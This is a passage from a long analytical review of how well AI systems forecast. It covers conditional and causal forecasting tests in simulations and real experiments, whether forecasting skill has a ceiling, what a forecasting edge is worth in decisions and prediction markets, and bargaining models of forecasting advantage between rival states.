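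In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The evidence supports "equal", but the claim that they beat top humans depends on Cassi's narrow lead on market questions and a single Cup win, either of which could be luck. Less than two weeks later, Wilson published the summer FutureEval results, in which the Pros still led by a quarter of a point.

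Alexander also estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

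## Where forecasting skill has not been shown, and whether it has a ceiling

The live tests mostly measure how well models predict whether something will happen within a few months. Strategic planners often want to know what will follow if they act, what the world will look like in ten years, or how fast AI itself will improve. There is much less evidence on how well models answer these questions. Some researchers also argue that no forecaster, human or machine, can do much better than the best people already do.

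### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given that another happens. A causal forecast gives the probability of an outcome if someone took a given action, other things being equal. Alexander shows how the two can differ. Suppose that in 2025 someone asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes even if Democrats do the economy no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might last into 2027.

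As a made-up example, suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak in 2026. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 60% after a weak 2026 and 10% after a strong one. The correct conditional forecast of a bad 2027 is then 43% if the Democrats win and 22.5% if they lose. The causal forecast is 35% either way, because the election has no effect on the economy.

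The 35% comes from making separate forecasts for a weak and a strong 2026, then weighting them by how likely each was before the election. A real election has many background factors like this one. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast, but Alexander points out that a model could do it fairly easily. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method goes wrong if the forecaster leaves out an important factor. It also fails if the forecaster holds fixed something that the election itself changes, such as tax policy in 2027, because that change is part of the election's effect.

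Conditional and causal forecasts are both hard to score. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. A causal forecast compares what would happen with and without some event, and we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer customers conditional forecasts, but models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Alexander reports this result without numbers and writes that the models seemed not to fully understand the concept. In November 2026, the experts he spoke to thought models were still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters. They expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

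### Replaying history in a game

To measure causal forecasts, the institute used Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on, so they can see what happens with and without the change.

In June, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described the first small trials. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast later turns. The researchers then changed the saved game, by turning one civilization into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and told the models about the change. All nine models' forecasts moved closer, on average, to what happened in the changed game, but they could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the original questions and 0.360 when the government changed, much worse than answering 50% every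 time. It scored 0.165 with a dummy condition that changed nothing, so the conditional wording alone did not cause the worse score.

A much larger test followed in November. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60 with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs is very close to its true probability *p*, which nobody can observe in real life. The researchers could therefore measure the error of a forecast *r* as (*p* − *r*)², without the luck of a single outcome affecting the score.

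In the conditional part of this test, 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the later game and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and their second forecasts were on average no better than their first. Their mean squared error was 0.119, or about 34 percentage points off. A forecast that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in the other games would have been about 25 points off, and no model did better than that.

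The models were just as bad at ordinary questions about Freeciv, so these results do not show that conditional questions are a special weakness. Someone who knew the true probability before learning the fact, and then ignored the fact, would have been only 12 points off, so most of the error probably came from forecasting the game badly. The models had not seen the other games, and the researchers ran them with as little reasoning as each allowed, so the best forecasting systems might do much better.

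To test causal questions, Lee and colleagues used a disease simulator instead of Freeciv. Models read a report on an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast how many more would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine the next day. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. That forecast is easy to beat, though. On the same outbreaks without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook set of epidemic equations that used only the figures in the report.

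### Causal forecasts in real experiments

Randomised trials allow a fairer test, because they measure causal effects in the real world. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. The models could not search the web, and the results came out after the models' training cutoffs.

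Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect. Some of that error is noise in the trials. For the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the model's remaining error was less than half that of predicting the average.

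The models also estimated their own uncertainty well. For five of the six, the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83% of them.

This is the best evidence so far that models can make causal forecasts, but Vivalt did not have people forecast the same studies, so it doesn't show whether models are better at this than experts. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, which may have made them easier to forecast. And no government randomises sanctions or invasions the way economists can randomise cash grants, so skill at forecasting trials may not carry over to the decisions that matter most in strategy.

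A different method has a model simulate survey respondents, some of whom receive a treatment, and compares the answers of the treated and untreated groups. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) checked this method against 11 interventions tried on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The simulated answers could look realistic even when the estimated effects were wrong.

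### Long-range questions

Nobody knows how well AI forecasts five or ten years ahead, because capable AI forecasters have not existed that long. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. People he works with have put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the question was too unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. He conceded that this looked bad, since he had just complained that other people would ignore AI forecasts. AI forecasters have no track record on such questions that could show whether he was right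 to discount their answers.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that people will keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition" (quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). But people also learn only from the past, so this claim needs separate evidence.

Simulations suggest that accuracy falls as models forecast further ahead. In the June trials in Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.287 at 150 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

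More capable models may not handle long horizons better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. In Freeciv, more capable models made better forecasts at 30 turns ahead (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at 210 turns (−0.42). For historical measles outbreaks in the US, they were likewise better at two weeks and worse at twenty. The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and extrapolated it further, so their forecasts were further off when it stopped. Claude Opus 4.6, given price data from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but followed the trend anyway. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

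This failure doesn't show up on yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether prices will double, a forecaster who expects them to triple and one who expects them to rise a millionfold will both answer "yes" and get the same score.

In the November test, the same researchers and one more colleague found the opposite in Freeciv. More capable models made better numerical forecasts at every horizon, and the typical mistake was to expect too little growth. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when this should happen at most 25% of the time. In the measles data, it happened 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Both findings could be true of measles if models usually guess too low but occasionally guess far too high, since a few huge errors can dominate an average. The conflict remains for Freeciv, and 20 weeks is in any case a short time for a strategist.

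Many long-range questions also concern rare events, such as wars and coups. On Freeciv events with an average true probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. The models also overestimated the probability of rare disasters in a city simulator, though more capable models did so less. Some overestimation is unavoidable, because the researchers chose these questions because the events were rare, and the models did not have that information. But a planner who used such forecasts without correcting them would prepare for far too many disasters.

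### Forecasts of AI progress

In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90 (lower is better), while a 50% forecast gets 0.25.

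Other forecasts were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI had reached 94% by September. In his comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

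Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt there is any special problem here. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. A long list of misses is stronger evidence, but these misses are not independent, because faster progress raises mathematics scores, coding scores and company revenues together. A forecaster who misjudges the overall pace can therefore be wrong in the same direction on dozens of questions, which should count as closer to one mistake than to dozens.

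The mistake may also be correctable. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both. Still, the 5% forecast came after more than a year of such surprises, so the correction was still incomplete.

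Although forecasters underestimated AI in some areas, most rightly expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. In early 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Some respondents added that beating the score would not mean much, and one pointed out that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually beat it by luck.

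People who forecast AI's capabilities well have had trouble forecasting other things. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at a well-known scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Extrapolating trends worked only for the technical predictions, and Nardo thinks politics and the economy will increasingly determine how AI develops. Most of this evidence comes from human forecasters, though, and there is still little on how well AI systems forecast AI progress.

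### The argument for a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in these forecasts cannot be eliminated because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

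If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − r)², and no forecaster can reduce the first term. The superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench in the October 2025 results. If their forecasts are typically ten percentage points off the true probabilities, perfect forecasts would have scored 0.071, and AI has little left to gain. If they are typically twenty points off, perfect forecasts would have scored 0.041, about half the superforecasters' score. Nobody observes p, so we can't tell from the score which is closer to the truth.

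AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that forecasting skill has a low ceiling, comparing most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. The newsletter's writer once helped test prediction markets on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found them barely more accurate than polls or very simple statistical models. If a simple rule gives the favourite a 60% chance and the true chance is 65%, forecasting 65% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. The writer therefore expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting.

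But the true chance of an event depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose an election looks like an even contest to anyone who reads the national news, so that the irreducible part of the score is 0.25. Local reports might reveal that the challenger's chance is 80% in half of such contests and 20% in the other half. For someone who reads them, the irreducible part falls to 0.16. People rarely have time to read everything relevant, but a model can read far more of it, so it may be able to remove some of the error that people can't. Some error will remain for any forecaster, for example when the outcome depends on a decision that a leader has not yet made.

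There is direct evidence that good forecasts still contain some removable error. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 resolved questions with forecasts from four fairly weak language models that could not search the web. The best of these models had an error 25% higher than the existing forecasts, yet adding the models reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The improvement is small, about 0.0025 on the Brier scale, and it was smaller where more people had taken part. Stronger models with access to news might find more to correct, so this improvement is a minimum. However, the test was a backtest, so some information about the outcomes may have leaked to the models.

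The trend in AI scores doesn't yet show whether AI will clearly surpass the best human forecasters. At the pace that Bastani and colleagues measured, about 0.016 a year, a model that matched the superforecasters' 0.081 would reach a perfect score of zero in about five years, which is impossible if events are at all random. Progress must therefore slow, but the trend does not show where. No live test has put AI clearly ahead of the best humans, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, but the results would look much the same if AI were just now passing the human level and still improving. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the answer will start to become clear by mid-2027 and be decisive by mid-2028.

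Alexander thinks that if AI levels off at the top human standard, Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about other skills too, including persuasion. AGI Friday disagrees and compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. Nobody can be better than anyone else at Candy Land, and this implies nothing about how good AI will become at science or programming.

A fair test of the prediction would have AI compete over several seasons against teams of top forecasters who can discuss the questions, update their answers and use simple tools. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's human baseline lacked discussion and updating. Metaculus' contests between bots and Pros come closer to a fair test, but many of their questions are not geopolitical. It would also help to agree beforehand on how large a lead counts as "meaningful".

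Another test is to give models the crowd's forecast and score them only on how much they improve on it, as Paleka and colleagues propose in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If that improvement grew with each generation of models, much of the crowd's error must have been removable. However, Tiwari and colleagues found that their models added only about half as much when they could see the existing forecast, so the test should also include models that can't see it.

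The claim that people are near the limit could be tested most directly in a game like Freeciv, where researchers can estimate *p*. The models fell well short of perfect forecasts there, although part of the gap was unavoidable because they saw only a summary of the game. There is no useful human result to compare with theirs. In the June pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than assigning equal probability to every possible answer. Nobody has published the same test with superforecasters.

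## What a better forecast is worth in decisions and markets

Even if AI forecasters never get far ahead of the best people, a small lead could make its owner rich or be worth nothing, depending on what the owner does with the forecast. The simplest cases are those where the forecast doesn't affect the event, such as when a company decides whether to fund a project or a trader bets on an election.

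### When a forecast changes a decision

Suppose a company considers many projects. Each costs 50 and returns 100 if it succeeds, and half of them succeed. A manager who knows only this base rate expects each project to return 50, so the company makes no profit on average whether it invests or not.

A forecaster now sorts the projects into two equal piles, one with a 70% chance of success and one with a 30% chance. The company funds only the first pile and earns 70 − 50 = 20 on average from each project in it, or 10 per project considered. A better forecaster, who sorts the projects into 80% and 20% piles, raises these figures to 30 and 15. Perfect foresight would earn 25 per project considered.

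A forecast that never changes a choice is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the same projects cost 20 each instead of 50, the company should fund them all, because even the 30% pile pays back 30 on average. The first forecaster is as accurate as before, but neither it nor the second forecaster now adds anything, since even the second's weaker pile just breaks even.

For the same reason, a lead over top human forecasters may not matter in a particular decision. If a project costs 50, the company will fund it whether the forecast is 70% or 80%. Small improvements pay off when the decision is close, or when someone makes many decisions and some of them are bound to be close. Suppose the costs of the projects are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the true chance of success is p and the company acts on a forecast of r, its average profit falls short of the best possible by:

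loss per project = 50 × (p − r)²

This is 50 times the forecaster's own part of the Brier score. Bastani and colleagues measured language models improving by about 0.016 a year, so a year of progress would be worth about 0.8 per project, or 0.8% of what a successful project pays. That hardly matters to someone with one project, but it could matter a lot to an investment fund that considers thousands.

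AI forecasters can also add value without being better than people, because they are much cheaper. In the first example, the forecast was worth a tenth of the prize. If a team of superforecasters charges $20,000, hiring them makes sense only for prizes above $200,000. If an AI forecast costs $8, it makes sense for any prize above $80. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few institutions use human superforecasters, and only for a few very important questions.

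### When the decision is a bet

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents, and the true chance of the event is 55%. Each contract earns 5 cents on average. But a bettor who stakes everything each time will soon lose it all, so the size of the bet matters too. The Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a true chance p and a price q:

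share of wealth to stake = (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

Here that is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. A win raises the bettor's wealth by 10% and a loss lowers it by 10%, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is:

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

Over 1,000 successive bets this adds up to about 5, so the bettor's wealth typically grows about 150-fold (e⁵) before fees. Yet the forecast beats the price by only 0.0025 on the Brier scale, a gain that AGI Friday treated as slight. An AI only slightly better than the market could therefore still make a lot of money, if it can find enough bets.

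Luck still matters a great deal. About two thirds of such bettors would end with 6 to 3,500 times their starting money, and about 6% would lose money.

The growth is also very sensitive to costs and forecast errors. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices raise the cost of the contract to 52 cents, the typical gain after 1,000 bets drops from 150-fold to 6-fold. If the bettor still pays 50 cents but believes the chance is 55% when it is really 52.5%, wealth typically doesn't grow, even though every bet is favorable. If the true chance is 50%, the bettor typically loses more than 99% of the money. Many bettors therefore stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends.

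### From $35 to $2 million

The founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. That is a gain of about 57,000-fold. With the edge in the example above, that gain would take about 2,200 successive bets, or ten a day. If the true chance were 60% and the price implied 50%, it would take about 540. A program that can bet on hundreds of markets a week could place that many bets in either case, so the growth doesn't require extraordinary foresight.

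Luck alone is unlikely to explain how a bettor multiplied their money 57,000 times, because someone who bets at fair prices with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing so. But luck probably helped, since we hear about the bettor who succeeded and not about people who lost their first $35.

The profit may also have come from something other than forecasting. In an interview, *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive Dan Schwarz says that most AIs making money on Polymarket do so by exploiting inconsistent prices, trading on news before others do, or making markets, rather than by trying to predict the future better. Making a market means offering to buy and sell the same contract and earning the difference in price.

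Repeating the feat starting from $2 million would be much harder, because a 10% stake would be $200,000 on a single contract. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) lists three Polymarket markets on economic data with total trading volumes of $69,472, $308,214 and $455,385. The stake would be almost three times the total volume of the smallest. The account must have grown fastest while it was small, and later bets must have been a smaller share of it or spread over many markets.

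When Alexander asked whether he could repeat his 57,000-fold gain, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. A second such gain would bring the account to $114 billion. By comparison, ordinary users have lost about half a billion dollars in total since Kalshi's launch, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026).

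### What trading agents have earned

Public trading experiments have mostly gone badly. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi. Over 57 days, all six lost between 16% and 31%. At least 71% of each model's settled bets were on the weather, so this was mostly a test of weather forecasting. The most accurate model, an early version of Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% after 25 days. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related bets went against it at once, and it finished down 20%. The same models also traded for a month on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. None lost more than 3% there, and the model with the best result made no trades.

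These losses are compatible with the evidence that AI forecasts about as well as top humans. To profit, a trader has to beat the market price, and no forecasting system in Murphy's comparison reliably did. Zhang and colleagues also gave their models only basic tools, so the best forecasting systems might have done better.

A forecaster who does beat the price must still decide how much to bet. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, analyse a rule that buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast r and the price q. If the true chance is p, the expected profit before trading costs is proportional to:

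(p − q)² − (p − r)² + (r − q)²

The first two terms give the forecaster's improvement on the market's Brier score. The third is the squared disagreement with the market, which is never negative. A forecaster who beats the price can therefore expect a profit, and so can some forecasters who don't beat it. Suppose the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is much less accurate than the price, but the true chance is also above the price, and the formula gives an expected profit of 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.08. A bettor who used the same forecast with the Kelly criterion would stake 80% of their wealth, and that wealth would typically shrink by about a quarter with each bet.

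Gu and colleagues tested betting rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had Brier scores 0.003 to 0.008 better than the market's, and a proportional betting rule applied to their forecasts returned 27% to 39% on the money staked. Using the Kelly criterion to bet on the same Gemini forecasts lost almost all the money. Bets on most of the 18 models' forecasts also lost money, and the simulation assumed that trades would not move prices.

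The researchers, one of whom works for Kalshi, then had Gemini 3 trade there with $200. After 26 days it had $361, a gain of 80%, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades. This suggests that a forecasting edge can be profitable after real fees and spreads, but a $200 account is too small to show whether it would still be profitable with larger bets.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested larger bets by simulating trades against the offers available on Polymarket. With stakes of up to $10, two of seven models made a profit, of 17.6% and 6.2%. Both returns shrank as the maximum stake rose to $1,000, because the models used up the cheapest offers and had to pay more for the rest. Even the small-stake profits are uncertain. They depended heavily on a few long shots that paid more than ten times the stake, and neither model's average return was more than about 1.4 standard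 errors above zero. The more profitable model was right less often (62% of the time, compared with 75%), which is possible because a correct bet at 90 cents earns only 11%, while one at 20 cents earns 400%.

The choice of betting rule can matter more than the forecasts. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied five rules to the same archive of about 60 bets, and the results ranged from a 55.5% loss to a 15.9% gain. The worst rule staked the most where the forecast was furthest from the market price. A similar rule worked for Gu and colleagues, but the forecasts here had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, and a poor forecaster's largest disagreements with the market are often its largest mistakes. The best rule dropped doubtful bets and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount on the rest, but it made only 42 trades, so its profit could easily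 be luck.

Agents have also struggled in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real cryptocurrency for three weeks. The median agent ended with 49% of its money, and 16% made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, which probably explains much of the loss. A later group of agents traded mostly with pretend money and made a profit on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange. They typically borrowed to make bets five times larger than their own stake, and borrowed just as much in volatile markets as in calm ones. Better forecasts alone would not fix this failure of risk control.

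In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six small and mid-sized models through 91 stock-trading backtests. None did significantly better than expected from its exposure to the overall market and to common investment styles. Wang also shows that backtests can easily exaggerate skill. A simple rule for trading on company headlines earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% when the test used actual publication times, because matching by date had let the rule trade on many headlines that came out after the market closed.

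The published record may understate what the best private systems earn. Schwarz says hedge funds are so secretive that outsiders would probably never learn if one were profiting from better forecasts. Forecasting companies, however, have a reason to advertise their successes. FutureSearch told Alexander that its stock portfolio had beaten the market by 25%, but Schwarz says the company's prediction-market results still fluctuate wildly because it has made too few trades. Preseen's bot has beaten every human in a Metaculus tournament on finance. These results make it plausible that some AI forecasters can profit from small bets, but nobody has publicly shown that they can do so with large sums.

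### Private gain and social value

Every dollar a trader wins on a prediction market comes from another trader. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed how much the private and social gains from foresight can differ. He distinguished the discovery of facts that would otherwise stay hidden from the foreknowledge of facts that time will reveal anyway, which is mostly what forecasting provides.

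Suppose the harvest is already in storage and grain costs 100 a tonne. Next month's official figures will show either a shortage, which raises the price to 140, or a glut, which lowers it to 60. A trader who learns of the shortage early can buy at 100 and gain 40 a tonne, which the seller misses out on. The trader would therefore pay up to 40 a tonne for the forecast, and rivals might spend as much trying to get it first. The forecast doesn't add any grain, so all of that spending would be wasted from society's point of view.

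The result changes if someone can still act on the information. A drought forecast before planting could lead farmers to choose a hardier crop. Even after the harvest, the trader's purchases may raise the price early enough that people eat less grain now and save more for the shortage. Prediction markets can have a similar benefit, because informed bets move the price closer to the true probability and anyone can see that price for free. The value of this information depends on whether it changes anyone's decisions.

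A public forecast can even do harm, because it can prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their fields, but not which. They can agree to share whatever survives. If a perfect forecast names the field before they agree, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to share. The same amount of grain survives either way, so both farmers might have preferred not to know.

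### Who gets the forecaster

In the example of projects that cost 50, the forecaster who sorts them into 70% and 30% creates value because firms avoid spending money on projects that will probably fail. Who receives that value depends on who has the forecaster. If only one firm does, it can buy the rights to the good projects cheaply and keep most of the gain of 20 on each. If many firms buy the same forecasts, they bid the price of those rights up to nearly 20. Most of the gain then goes to whoever owned the rights, though the forecast seller may take a share in fees. If everyone has the forecaster, the owners know from the start what their projects are worth, and nobody can buy them cheaply.

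A betting market has no such gain to share. A single firm with a better forecaster can profit at other traders' expense until its trades have corrected the prices. Once many firms have it, competition reduces the profit to roughly what it costs to find and make the bets. If everyone used it, hardly any mistaken prices would be left to exploit. Astral Codex Ten expects the market to stop short of this, with bots competing to collect money from sports fans who bet badly.

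Even when forecasts are cheap, large traders gain more from them than small ones. A $50 bet at 50 cents, with a true chance of 55%, earns $5 on average, which is less than the $8 forecast costs. A fund that can stake $50,000 on the same contract earns $5,000 on average from the same $8 forecast. Large traders can also react faster and may pay less to trade. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi recruits hedge funds and quantitative trading firms as market makers, so ordinary users often bet against them. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterm elections, according to an analysis cited in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Better AI forecasters would probably increase such losses for people who keep betting without them.

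Universal access could also lead everyone to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated markets with ten language models as traders and found that they were all right or all wrong far more often than independent traders would be. If most of the money in a market were bet on the forecasts of similar models, their shared mistakes would remain in the price, and the largest profits would go to someone whose forecaster was different enough not to share them.

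## Forecasting advantage between rival states

A state can make its moves harder for a rival to forecast by hiding its plans, planting false signs of them, or changing them once it suspects that the rival has guessed them. How much the rival could gain from a better forecaster depends largely on how well these defences work, and on whether the rival's leaders act on the forecasts.

### How disagreement about a war can cause one

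War is expensive, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree to a similar outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from doing this.

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. If both think A has a 55% chance of winning, A expects 55 − 10 = 45 from a war and B expects 45 − 10 = 35. Any split that gives A between 45 and 65 is better for both than war.

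Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70%, while B puts A's chance at only 40%. A expects 60 from a war, so it demands at least 60. B expects 50, so it concedes at most 50. No split satisfies both, even though they would save 20 between them by not fighting. In general, a deal is possible if:

(A's estimate of its chance − B's estimate of A's chance) × prize ≤ A's cost + B's cost

Here the left side is 30 and the right side is 20. A forecast that both states trusted could prevent the war by bringing their estimates closer together.

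Whether AI can supply such a forecast depends on why the two sides disagree. Sometimes analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions because wars are complicated. Better forecasters should reduce this kind of disagreement, since two good forecasters with the same information should give similar answers. But each side also has secrets, and Fearon explains why it may not share them. A government may want to look stronger than it is to get a better deal, or it may have a plan of attack that would fail if the rival knew about it.

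A state with a better AI forecaster might know that its rival is too optimistic about a war but be unable to prove it. Japan had this problem with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan's intelligence service was far better, so Japan knew much more about Russian forces than Russia knew about Japan's. Japan repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused. Japan then attacked and won the war. It could not have corrected Russia's mistake beforehand, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims and explaining its war plan would have endangered the plan.

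### When only one side has the forecast

War can start even when both sides agree on who would win, if one doesn't know how willing the other is to fight. In another of Fearon's models, A seizes a share of the territory and B must accept this or go to war.

A again has a 55% chance of winning and a war cost of 10, but B may now be either resolute, with a cost of 10, or reluctant, with a cost of 30. A resolute B will let A take up to 65, and a reluctant B up to 85. A can take 65 without having to fight. If it takes 85, a reluctant B will accept but a resolute B will fight, and a war is worth only 45 to A.

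If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is reluctant, taking 85 is worth 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 45 = 61 on average. A therefore takes 65 and there is no war. If the chance is 60%, taking 85 is worth 69, so A takes the risk. Now give A an AI forecaster that tells it which kind of rival it faces:

| Chance that B is reluctant | A's forecaster | A's average gain | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 65 | 0% |
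| 40% | Right 90% of the time | 71 | 6% |
| 40% | Always right | 73 | 0% |
| 60% | None | 69 | 40% |
| 60% | Right 90% of the time | 75 | 4% |
| 60% | Always right | 77 | 0% |

The forecaster always benefits A, but its effect on peace depends on what A would have done without it. If A would have gambled, a good forecaster prevents most of the resulting wars. If A would have been cautious, the same forecaster leads A to take more, and a wrong forecast sometimes causes a war. In the 40% case, a reluctant B usually loses 20 because it can no longer pass as resolute. In the 60% case, A would have taken 85 anyway, so B loses nothing because of the forecaster, and a reluctant B gains 20 if the forecaster wrongly classifies it as resolute.

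### When both sides forecast correctly and still fight

Accurate forecasts don't help prevent war if attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war. Both agree that A has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40% chance if B does. A can then expect 60 from attacking first, and B can expect 50. These add up to more than the territory is worth, so however they split it, at least one of them would do better by attacking. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that a first-strike advantage more often just narrows the range of deals both sides would accept.

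AI could increase that advantage by helping an attacker find what the defender has hidden. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) warns that a better understanding of a rival can encourage "adventurism" by making victory look likely. The paper, from OpenAI, draws on interviews with national security leaders.

An accurate forecast can cause a war. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 in each of two years. The winner of a war keeps it for the remaining time, and B loses 10 by fighting. A has a 20% chance of winning this year, but everyone correctly expects this to rise to 80% next year. If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 this year, and next year A will be strong enough to demand 90. B would get at most 110 in total, so it attacks. A would like to promise to demand less next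 year, but nobody can enforce the promise.

The same reasoning applies to competition over AI itself. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that has fallen behind has little reason to attack the leader's AI programme if AI's military benefits arrive gradually, but much more if it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage suddenly.

### The case for a large advantage

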